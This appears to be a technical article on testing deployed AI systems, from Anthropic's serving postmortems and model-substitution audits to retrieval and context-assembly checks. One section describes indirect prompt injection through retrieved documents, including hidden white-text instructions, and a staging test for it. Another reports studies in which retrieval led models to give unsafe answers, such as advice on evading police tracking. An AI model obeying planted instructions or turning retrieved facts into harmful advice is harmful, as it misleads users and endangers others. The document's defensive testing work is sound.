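In August 2025, Claude users began to complain that its answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the problem to three faults in the systems that served the model.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
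| Output corruption | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

The misrouting sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version with a context window of one million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

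About 30% of the people using Claude Code had at least one message misrouted during the period. Even a rare fault is likely to affect someone who sends many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouting. The actual routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's next request would probably go there too. Some people therefore had bad service for a whole session while others noticed nothing. A breakdown by user or server would show this pattern, which an average over all requests hides.

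The output corruption came from a misconfiguration on Anthropic's TPUs, chips that Google designed for AI. The misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. As a result, Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and obvious syntax errors appeared in code. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

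### How the likeliest token disappeared

The compiler bug took longer to understand. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, and this bug affected the program that picks Claude's next token.

1. For each token, Claude computes a probability for every candidate. The sampling code keeps the likeliest candidates, typically until their probabilities add up to 0.99 or 0.999, and picks one of them at random.
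2. Claude is too large for one TPU, so the candidates are spread over many chips, which have to agree on a ranking. Claude computed the probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some of the steps to 32 bits for speed. Steps that should have agreed on the likeliest token then sometimes disagreed, and that token dropped out.
3. In December 2024, engineers noticed the token disappearing at temperature 0 and added a workaround.
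4. In August 2025, they traced the problem to the mixed precision and rewrote the sampling code. They released the new code on 26 August without the workaround, which they thought it no longer needed.
5. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug. To save time, the code used an approximate method of finding the top candidates. It was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least likely ones, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results and could lose the likeliest token.

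The second bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's engineers reduced the bug to a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs. This was a small-scale version of the cross-host test. They then switched to an exact method, which they found was not nearly as slow as it used to be.

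Fixing a real fault had exposed another one, so a team should find out what else an old workaround affects before removing it. One way is to run the new code with and without the workaround at several batch sizes.

### Why the evaluations missed all three

Anthropic says its evaluations "simply didn't capture" what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An agent that writes a stray character, sees the error message and corrects it still gets full marks on a coding test. The evaluations were also noisy, and when the misrouting affected 0.8% of requests, it would hardly have changed a pass rate.

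The company now plans to run quality tests continuously on its production systems to catch faults such as the load-balancing error. A test that goes directly to a healthy server can't detect a router that sends customers to the wrong one. The privacy limits on reading conversations slowed the search, and so did a confusing pattern of complaints. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random variation, and nobody immediately connected the surge of complaints on 29 August with that day's load-balancing change.

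A customer could have found some of these problems from outside. Neither the corruption nor the compiler bug affected Bedrock or Google Cloud, so sending the same prompts to Anthropic's API and to one of those platforms might have exposed a difference. This comparison would have been less useful for the misrouting, which also affected Bedrock, though it peaked there at only 0.18% of requests.

### What access to weights and activations adds

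With access to the weights, engineers can also compare the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs. In one case, a bug in vLLM cut a Gemma model's score on a benchmark by nearly 30% without any error message. Asked to total a food order, the model added "15 + 15 + 15" instead of 15 + 3 + 2. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the fault in the model's attention code, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones.

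Ekka runs the same prompt through the faulty program and a trusted reference, matches up their components and computes an error ratio for each one:

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

X_T is the component's output in the suspect program and X_R is its output in the reference, both at the usual low precision. Y_R is the reference's output at full precision, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A ratio near 1 means the suspect program is about as inaccurate as ordinary rounding would make it. The first component where the ratio jumps and stays high is the likely source of the error. On a benchmark of real bugs, Ekka identified the right cause on the first attempt 80% of the time, at about $30 per case.

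Output tests can't provide this, because similar symptoms have causes in many parts of the serving software. Among 70 resolved bugs, Gu and colleagues attributed 31% to the serving program's own logic, 26% to its version of the model, 24% to low-level arithmetic code and 19% to numerical precision alone. But the method works only if the error begins in a particular component. When Pape and colleagues compared layers to find the source of ordinary numerical drift, they found small differences that accumulated rather than a single failing layer. A reference implementation also doesn't help with a learned fault such as sycophancy, because it would run the same weights and produce the same flattery.

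### Serving faults that raise no alarm

Many companies reach their models through a gateway, software that passes requests to several providers and handles limits and retries. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) classifies gateway failures by the layer where they begin and by whether ordinary monitoring detects them. The five layers are network, streaming, conversation state, model behaviour, and cost and usage limits. A "loud" failure produces an error or a crash, while a "silent" one returns a normal success code with damaged content.

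They searched the public bug reports of three gateways and ran their own stress tests. They included only specific failures with a source others could check and a fully understood mechanism. This narrowed dozens of candidates to five entries, three loud and two silent. Three of the five came from the bug reports of one gateway, LiteLLM, and two from the stress tests.

In one of the silent failures, a model correctly requested two files at once, but the gateway gave both requests the same number. The receiving software joined them into one malformed request, and the error appeared only on the next turn, where it looked like a network problem. In the other, a program that stored conversation histories worked almost perfectly with 5 simultaneous conversations. With 100, it mixed fragments of different conversations and only about 28% stayed coherent, but it still reported success every time.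 The model was not at fault in either case, and testing it directly with the correct context would have shown this.

Pandey and Singh conclude that the most severe failures are silent, but two cases are weak evidence for that, and one of them occurred in their own evaluation software. They found no case to list under model behaviour, which they take as a sign that such failures are hard to document. Their rules also make such a case unlikely, because few learned faults have a mechanism that anyone can trace through code. The scheme is more useful as a reminder to test with many simultaneous conversations and to check content as well as success codes.

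### Noticing that a model has changed

A provider may alter a model without renaming it, so users have to keep testing to detect changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap test. It sends the single letter "x", requests one token and records the log probabilities of the top candidates, which measure how likely the model was to produce each one. These numbers fluctuate, so the test averages them over repeated requests and checks whether the averages from two periods differ by more than chance would explain.

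The method scored an AUC of 0.915 on 290 slightly altered copies of five open models. AUC is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing. An older method that compares longer texts scored 0.670. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the older method. The new method was also run on 189 real endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) for more than four months, and it flagged several likely changes.

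Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned log probabilities. For the rest, their paper *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely. A tiny change in the model can shift the balance between them, as rounding did between "Queens" and "New York City", so the returned tokens are enough to detect it. The researchers report performance matching the best methods that use log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of existing methods. Neither approach reveals whether the change was in the weights, the system prompt, the graphics processors or something else.

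### Detecting a substituted model

A reseller can also charge for one model and serve a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial services that sell access to well-known models and found 17 of them in use in 187 research papers. The researchers tested 24 endpoints from three of these services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers to special prompts with those of known models. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's API and about 37% through the unofficial services. The researchers treat a fingerprint match as evidence of substitution, not proof, and they don't extend their results to the other 14 services.

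The main difficulty in detecting a substituted model is that honest providers also serve the same model differently. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, which prompts a model for random numbers or strings and analyzes the pattern in its answers. When a gateway sent 30% of requests to another model, IRIS detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of tests. But when it compared providers that offered the same model, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs. The paper attributes this to real differences in numerical precision and arithmetic code, so the flags were correct in that sense but would be poor grounds for accusing a provider of fraud.

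Much the same applies to *AgentProv* (2026), which identifies a model by the tools it chooses and told the two models apart in all 630 pairs it tested. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later reimplemented it and found that it falsely flagged 20% of honest services even when they ran in their default configuration. *CertClaim* tested six existing methods, and all of them flagged honest providers who had made a permitted change, such as a new system prompt. Three, including IRIS, rejected every honest service that had switched reasoning off. Collecting more data can lead to more false flags, because it makes the test more sensitive to harmless differences.

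Lu and colleagues therefore list the configurations a provider may use and reject its claim only if none of them can explain all the evidence. Their method kept false accusations within its 5% limit, allowing for sampling error, in all 18 settings they tried. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it detected 97% of substitutes on average. It was weaker at recognising models made by blending the claimed model's weights with those of a close relative, with an AUC of 0.877. For closed models, the reference answers come from the maker's API, so the method can check a reseller but can't show whether the maker has served the right model.

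Partial substitution is harder to detect because most answers are genuine. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) measure how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. An honest provider's settings tend to shift this measure for all the answers together, so the method adjusts for a common shift before counting the answers that are still unusually surprising. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest from their documentation and a short probe. The table gives its detection rates for a service that claims to run Qwen3.8-27B, using 200 requests with ordinary settings and long answers.

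| What the provider secretly serves | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an independent host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are for the same model from different hosts, so how a host serves a substitute model can hide the substitution almost completely. The method also needs the claimed model's weights, which rules out closed models. One provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. A customer whose provider fails such an audit should first ask which system prompt, precision and sampling settings the provider uses, then repeat the test with the reference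 set up the same way.

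## Testing the stored and retrieved data

Even a model that works perfectly will give an outdated answer if the search returns last year's leave policy instead of the current one. Before a document can support an answer, software has to extract its text, split it into chunks, index them, search the index and rank the results. A tester can follow one document through these steps and look for the first step where the needed fact is missing or wrong.

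| Step | Typical failure | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | A document never enters the store, or an old copy stays in it | Compare the store's documents and versions with the owner's own list |
| Parsing (extracting the text) | Tables fall apart, digits change, crossed-out text looks valid | Compare the extracted text with the original page |
| Splitting | A rule and the words that explain it end up in different chunks | Read the chunks that should answer each test question |
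| Indexing | Chunks are missing, or their embeddings don't match those of the questions | Search for a chunk using its own text, which should return it at or near the top |
| Search | The right chunk is not among the candidates | Measure recall over a long list of results |
| Ranking | The right chunk is too low on the list to reach the model | Compare recall over the long list with recall over the few results the model gets |
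| Permissions | The search returns a passage the user may not read | Ask the same question from accounts with different rights |

### Parsing and splitting

Many company documents are scans or PDFs, so a parser has to turn page images into text. Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, ran ten parsers on 570 difficult business documents and gave each parser's output to the same question-answering system. One contract set a delivery deadline of 60 days and a penalty of $2,000 a day. The earlier terms of 90 days and $5,000 were crossed out but still on the page. The parser read every character correctly but dropped the strikethrough, leaving "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The model couldn't determine which terms applied and attributed the conflict to "drafting errors".

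On documents where crossing-out, colour or bold type carries meaning, the parsing programs scored 82.9%, but the system answered only 52.8% of questions correctly. On watermarked pages, the programs scored 80.5% and the system answered 90.2% of questions correctly, probably because a model can often work out a damaged word from the words around it. A parser's accuracy score is therefore a poor predictor of how accurately the system will answer questions.

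Sun and colleagues also replaced one parser's output with a correct transcription, a substitution test at the start of the pipeline. Compared with the correct transcription, the parser's text lowered both the share of evidence retrieved and the share of right answers by 20 to 22 percentage points on extremely long or wide pages, so the search was missing the evidence. On the visually styled documents, the evidence retrieved fell by 10.6 points but right answers fell by 41.2. The search usually found the right passage, but the parsed text had lost its meaning. Anyone who read only the trace would see the right passage followed by a wrong answer and would probably blame the model.

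A single wrong character can matter more than a page of minor errors. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) shows a parser changing the total on a shipping document from USD 426,370 to USD 420,370, while copying the amount in words correctly. *ParseBench-2* (2026) ranks errors by severity for this reason and counts a dropped or added "not" as critical. A tester with little time should check numbers, negations, tables and crossed-out text first. Some of these checks are easy to automate, such as comparing amounts in figures with amounts in words.

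Splitting text into chunks can damage it even when the parser extracted it correctly. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* gives an example in which a chunk began just after the sentence that said a travel company had launched an online booking platform. The system found the right document but answered that the platform "is not specified". In another example, the chunk that explained why the Philippines has so many typhoons referred to the Philippines only as "the country", so the search treated the chunk as irrelevant.

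Larger chunks reduce these problems but mix subjects, which makes each subject harder to find and gives the model more unrelated text to misuse. Overlapping neighbouring chunks, or splitting the text at headings and paragraphs, often helps. Good test questions for this step have answers near a boundary between chunks.

### Missing, outdated and forbidden documents

When a system doesn't retrieve the right passage, the document may be missing from the store, or the search may have failed to find it. The tester should check that the document is in the store before anyone adjusts the search.

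Testers can also learn from removing a document on purpose. IMDA describes KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's government technology agency that generates questions from a set of documents, then removes the relevant information one piece at a time to see whether the model still answers. Suppose the staff assistant still answers "3 months" after the tester has removed the current leave policy. Either the store holds another copy of the rule, perhaps in a list of frequently asked questions, or the model is answering without a source.

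Forgotten copies of old documents can keep an AI system giving outdated answers. HR may replace the official policy but leave the old rule on an intranet page, in a slide deck and in an archived email. After a figure in a policy changes, the tester can search the whole index for the old figure and time how long the new one takes to appear. IMDA advises updating the test's reference answers as well as the documents.

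Permissions need their own test because the search may have access to everything in the store. The tester can put an invented phrase in a document that only HR may read, ask about it from an ordinary employee's account, and look for the phrase in both the retrieved passages and the answer. If the phrase appears in the passages, the permission check has failed, even if the model did not repeat it. Repeating the test from an account that has just lost access is also worthwhile, because some indexes keep a copy of the permissions from the day they were built.

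### Recall and precision at k

Two measures describe how well a search works when the system keeps only the first k results:

recall at k = relevant passages among the first k / all relevant passages in the store

precision at k = relevant passages among the first k / k

Say an employee asks how long unused leave carries over, whether the rule covers part-time staff and how to apply. Three chunks in the store are relevant, one for each part of the question, and the search ranks them first, fourth and eighth.

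| k | Relevant chunks found | Recall at k | Precision at k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 = 33% | 1/1 = 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 = 33% | 1/3 = 33% |
| 5 | 2 | 2/3 = 67% | 2/5 = 40% |
| 10 | 3 | 3/3 = 100% | 3/10 = 30% |

If the assistant gives the model only five passages, the chunk containing one part of the answer will be missing. The search did find that chunk, so the fault is in the ranking or the five-passage limit. If the chunk were missing even from the first 50 results, the tester should check the search, the index or the documents. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* describes a real case of bad ranking. A system was asked which of two defendants received the longer sentence. It found both sentences but ranked the eight-year one too low to pass to the model, and then answered that the defendant with four years had the longer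 sentence.

IMDA suggests starting with recall, because models tend to be good at ignoring irrelevant passages. If recall is high and the answers are still poor, too much irrelevant material may be the problem. Recall is harder to measure than precision, because someone has to list every relevant passage in the store. If test authors write a question from one passage and don't list another that answers it equally well, the test penalises a search that returns the second. Without a list, testers can measure only precision, by having a person or a model judge each retrieved passage.

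### Relevant passages can still be insufficient

A passage can be about the right subject without containing the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of passages as sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible, definite answer to the question. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the passage "Ali lives in Paris" is relevant but insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

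The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so a rater can judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer. But this also means last year's leave policy counts as sufficient for the leave question.

Sorting answers by sufficiency and correctness gives four groups, each of which points to different parts of the system:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient passages | No sign of a fault on this question | The model misread the passages, a later step cut them off, or the documents themselves are wrong or outdated |
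| Insufficient passages | The model knew or guessed the answer, so retrieval needs attention although the test passed | Routing, search, ranking or an earlier data step failed, or no document has the answer. The model should also have declined to answer |

Refusals need to be counted separately. When the passages don't contain enough information to answer the question, the model is right to say "I can't find this in the policies", but retrieval may still need fixing. A refusal despite sufficient passages belongs with the wrong answers in the top row.

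Joren and colleagues labelled 115 deliberately difficult questions by hand and found that 63 had sufficient passages and 52 did not. The table shows how three leading models of 2024 responded.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
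| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

Better retrieval would have helped all three models, but each still failed to answer 14% to 18% of the questions correctly when it had sufficient passages. In those cases, Claude mostly declined to answer and Gemini mostly gave a wrong answer, and these failures need different fixes. Newer models would presumably do better, so the method is now more useful than the percentages.

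On larger public question sets, the models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to knowledge from training. Others came from guesses on yes-or-no questions or from rater mistakes. As in the *RAG-X* tests, such answers can hide a weak search. Questions about a company's private rules reduce this problem because the model is less likely to have seen the answers in training.

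Retrieval also made the models decline to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is intended, since retrieval gave the models information they could use to answer. But a test set should include questions that the documents don't answer, to check whether the assistant still declines them.

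Labelling by hand is slow, so the researchers also tried automatic raters. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched the human labels on 93% of the 115 questions. A simple check for whether the expected answer appeared in the passages matched the labels on 81%.

### Two meanings of faithfulness

To score faithfulness, a grader, usually a model, splits the answer into claims and checks each one against the retrieved passages. A strict grader accepts only claims that the passages support, while a lenient one accepts any claim they don't contradict. AI Verify Foundation warned about this ambiguity.

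Suppose the assistant says that leave carries over for 3 months, that employees can apply online and that the rule excludes part-time staff. The retrieved passages support the first claim, contradict the second by requiring a paper form, and don't mention part-time staff. The answer scores 33% under the strict meaning, which counts only supported claims, and 67% under the lenient one, which counts every claim the passages don't contradict.

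IMDA uses the strict meaning. It also recommends a tool, DeepEval, whose grader decides whether each claim is "truthful" given the passages. That word could fit either meaning. Giving a tool an answer with an invented claim about a subject the passages don't cover is a quick way to check which meaning it uses. The strict meaning is usually better for a company assistant, because employees will act on an invented exception whether or not a document contradicts it.

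Neither meaning of faithfulness requires an answer to be true. An answer copied from last year's policy is faithful to it, so the score won't show that the policy is out of date.

Faithfulness is most useful for explaining a bad result. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a test of Singapore Airlines' website assistant with 2,800 questions, most of them synthetic. The testers first compared the claims in each final answer with those in a reference answer. They then used retrieval precision, retrieval recall and faithfulness to locate the problems. An unsupported statement could come from an irrelevant document, or the model could have made it up, and the first score doesn't show which. Resaro doesn't publish the results.

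### From seven failure points to controlled experiments

Much of this testing grew out of work published in 2024. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) lists failures found in three projects in research, education and biomedicine. The answer may be missing from the documents, rank too low, or drop out before it reaches the context. The model may also fail to extract the answer, use the wrong format, give the wrong level of detail or leave part of the answer out. In August 2024, *RAGChecker* provided separate measures for the search and the model and applied them to eight systems.

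Later work covers earlier stages of the process. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* lists 16 types of error, including the splitting errors that the seven points lack, but it excludes faults in the documents themselves, such as an outdated policy. Sun and colleagues also test parsing. Most of the checks above work before release, so Barnett and colleagues' conclusion that teams can validate a retrieval-augmented system only while it is in operation now looks too pessimistic. Real users will still ask questions that nobody thought to test, however.

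### What later stages notice when the evidence is damaged

Some products pass evidence through several model calls. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) tested whether later calls catch damage from an earlier step, using the model GLM-5.2 and 60 cases based on complaints to an American consumer-finance regulator. Each case had a clean version and three damaged ones: a summary that lost details, a version that lacked required items, and a version that contained conflicting information. For every version, the model first made a decision, then audited the evidence and the decision, and finally handled the case as an escalation. The 720 calls cost about $2.27 in total.

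The audit and recovery results cover only the outputs that followed the required format, and many didn't. Among those that did, all 141 audits of damaged cases reported the damage, but six also gave false assurance. None of the 112 escalations led to recovery. Rahman didn't test whether fetching more documents or asking a person would have helped, so the escalation step may have had no means of recovering. A warning is useful only if it triggers an action such as going back to the original document.

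At the decision step, 51% of outputs from clean evidence had the right format, compared with 85% from the lossy summaries. A team that monitored only formatting would have wrongly concluded that the summaries had improved the system. Rahman doesn't establish why the summaries led to better formatting, though the low score on clean evidence left plenty of room for improvement.

The perfect detection rate deserves some suspicion. Detection and step success were both scored from the model's own output fields, which no person checked. A step that correctly reported inadequate evidence could therefore count as a failure. The prompts are not public, so outsiders can't check whether their wording alerted the model to the damage. The experiment also ran only once, with one model.

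A team can still easily reuse this design by starting with questions its assistant answers correctly and altering the passages that support the answers. It can delete the key sentence, replace it with an outdated version, or add one that contradicts it, then record whether the assistant notices the problem and what it does next. The test should also include unaltered passages, because an assistant that flags everything would detect every altered passage without being able to tell the two apart.

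### Retrieval can make a model less safe

Retrieving text from trusted documents can make a model's answers less safe. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

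Harmful documents explain only part of the increase. An automated check flagged harmful material in just 5.3% of the retrieved sets, and Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time when the documents were safe. Models sometimes turned harmless facts into harmful advice, such as using a passage about police tracking cars by GPS to explain how to evade pursuit. They also sometimes added dangerous details from their own training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers barely changed, from 0.3% without retrieval to 0.7% with safe documents. Some of the effect may come from the prompts, because only the retrieval version told the model to answer from the documents.

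To separate the possible causes, a follow-up by Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the harmful answer, documents on the same subject without the answer, and random harmless documents. Every model was least safe when the documents contained the answer. When the documents only covered the subject, three models stayed near or below their original rate of unsafe answers, a fourth rose slightly, and only Qwen-2.5-7B gave clearly more unsafe answers. Random documents made all five models safer, so extra text alone doesn't seem to be the cause.

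The earlier finding about safe documents therefore appears to hold only for some models. The results also depend on the three automated safety judges, whose ratings agreed only moderately in two of the three pairings. The study counted an answer as unsafe when at least two judges rated it unsafe.

Some of the safety was accidental. When given random documents, the models often declined because they couldn't find the information, rather than because the request was harmful. Adding the missing document may end that kind of refusal, so testers should count the two kinds separately. Similarly, the Gemma model tested by An and colleagues looked safe partly because it was bad at using documents. It also refused 22.2% of a set of harmless questions.

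Closed-box tests of the whole application, like those by Goh and colleagues, can catch unsafe answers that a safety test of the bare model would miss. A team can check whether retrieval causes these answers by sending the same harmful questions through the application with its normal search, with the search off, and with unrelated documents.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Retrieved text can also contain instructions. A model receives its developer's instructions and the retrieved passages as one stretch of text, and it may follow a sentence in a document as if the developer had written it. IMDA calls this an indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrives through material the model reads instead of the user's message. The risk is greatest where outsiders can add to the store, for example through job applications, customer emails or public web pages.

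To test safely whether the model follows instructions in retrieved text, the tester can add a document to a staging copy of the system. The document contains useful content and an instruction to end the answer with an invented word. The tester then asks a question that should retrieve it. If the answer ends with that word, the model has probably followed the instruction. If it doesn't, the tester should check the trace before recording a pass, because the search may not have returned the passage containing the instruction.

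Testers should also vary the instruction's wording and location, including footnotes, table cells and white text on a white background. A reviewer won't see the white text, but a parser that reads the file's text layer may extract it. Testers can find it by comparing the extracted text with the visible page, as they do to find lost strikethrough. The company can then remove invisible text during parsing and restrict who may add documents, although visible instructions can still get through.

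## Testing what reaches the model's context

A search can return the right passage without the model ever receiving it. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that tool descriptions and tool results compete with everything else for space in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in. In some assistants, stored memories of the user also take up space. When the material doesn't fit, the code that assembles the context has to drop or shorten something, often without notifying the model.

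| Fault | Example in the staff assistant | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Silent truncation | The leave policy stops before the 3-month rule | The policy's last sentence is in the context |
| Conflicting instructions | One line asks for full explanations, another for one-sentence answers | A person reads all the instructions together |
| Bad ordering | An old policy comes after the current one, with no dates | Order and labels of the passages |
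| Lost history | The employee mentioned working part-time, but that message is gone | Earlier messages that affect the answer are still there |
| Faulty summary | A summary omits "don't submit anything until I confirm" | Every restriction from the user survives |
| Stale memory | A stored note lists the employee as part-time after a move to full-time | The note matches the current HR record |
| Too many tools | Tool descriptions fill most of the window | Number of tokens used by each part |

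### Checking the context without a model

The basic test stops the assistant just before it calls the model and saves the exact request. This is called rendering the context. Ordinary software checks can then confirm that each required item is present, whole, current and in the right place. For the leave question, they would confirm that the leave policy is present, that its last sentence and version number match HR's copy, that it is in the part of the context reserved for documents, and that no older version is there too.

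These checks don't run the model, so they take little compute and give the same result every time. A team can repeat thousands of them after every code change. The most useful cases push the system close to its limits, such as the longest policy, a 60-message conversation, a session resumed the next day, or an account with every tool switched on. In a staging copy, the tester can add an invented code word to the end of each document. If the word is missing from the context, something cut the document short.

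The tester has to check the final version of the input, as the model receives it. Anthropic's API, for example, can delete old tool results and reasoning when instructed, so a request may contain a whole conversation and an instruction to discard most of it. The tester should check these instructions too. Comparing the provider's input token count with the tester's own can also reveal that content was lost before it reached the model.

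Tool descriptions deserve a separate check because they can fill most of the context window before the user types anything. At PayPal, they would take up 140,200 tokens, or 70.1% of a 200,000-token window, according to *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026).

A long list of tools also makes it harder for the model to choose the right one. In *HumanMCP* (2026), GPT-4o-mini found the right tool 98.2% of the time among 10 tools and 88.2% among 100. Newer models probably do better, but they can still mix up similar tools. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites guidance from Anthropic that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) also lists overlapping tools and missing argument types as causes.

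Software can find missing argument types and near-identical tool descriptions without running a model. To measure how the available tools affect the agent, the tester can run the same requests with every tool visible, then with only the tools each request needs. The second run should leave out tools that are useful only at a later step, since *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) includes these among the plausible but unsuitable tools that mislead agents.

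### Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, none of which affected the model's API.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
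| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Each change affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

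Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it answers. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic changed the default to medium. Its tests had shown that the medium setting gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the lower intelligence. Notices about the setting didn't help much, since most people kept the default.

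The deletion of earlier reasoning was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that the reasons for earlier edits stay in context. Anthropic also caches recent prompts to make the next request faster and cheaper, but the cache expires after a period of inactivity. The company meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to save the user time and money. Instead, Claude Code had the API delete it on every later turn of the session, keeping only the most recent block.

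If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the current turn's reasoning disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its decisions, and users noticed that it repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The deletions also made requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people's usage limits ran out unusually fast.

### Why nobody caught the deletion bug

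The change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It caused a bug only in sessions idle for over an hour, which a quick test is unlikely to create. Two unrelated changes also hid the bug. One was an internal experiment with message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so testers missed it even in versions built for the public. Finding the cause took more than a week.

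Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 didn't find it. The company now plans to give the reviewer more repositories and have more staff use the exact public version.

A context check could probably have caught the bug. The tester would start a session, move the clock forward by more than an hour, send three more messages and compare the three requests. Only the first of these should include an instruction for the API to delete old reasoning. Counting the reasoning blocks in the outgoing requests might not have revealed the bug, because the API deleted them after receiving each request. The check would also have had to run on the public version, without the internal experiment.

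Users' records can also reveal this kind of decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. The postmortem doesn't confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms she reported fit well with the three causes it identifies.

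### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Anthropic added the length limit because Opus 4.7 tended to write too much. The limit was 25 words for text between tool calls and 100 words for final responses, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each one, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit.

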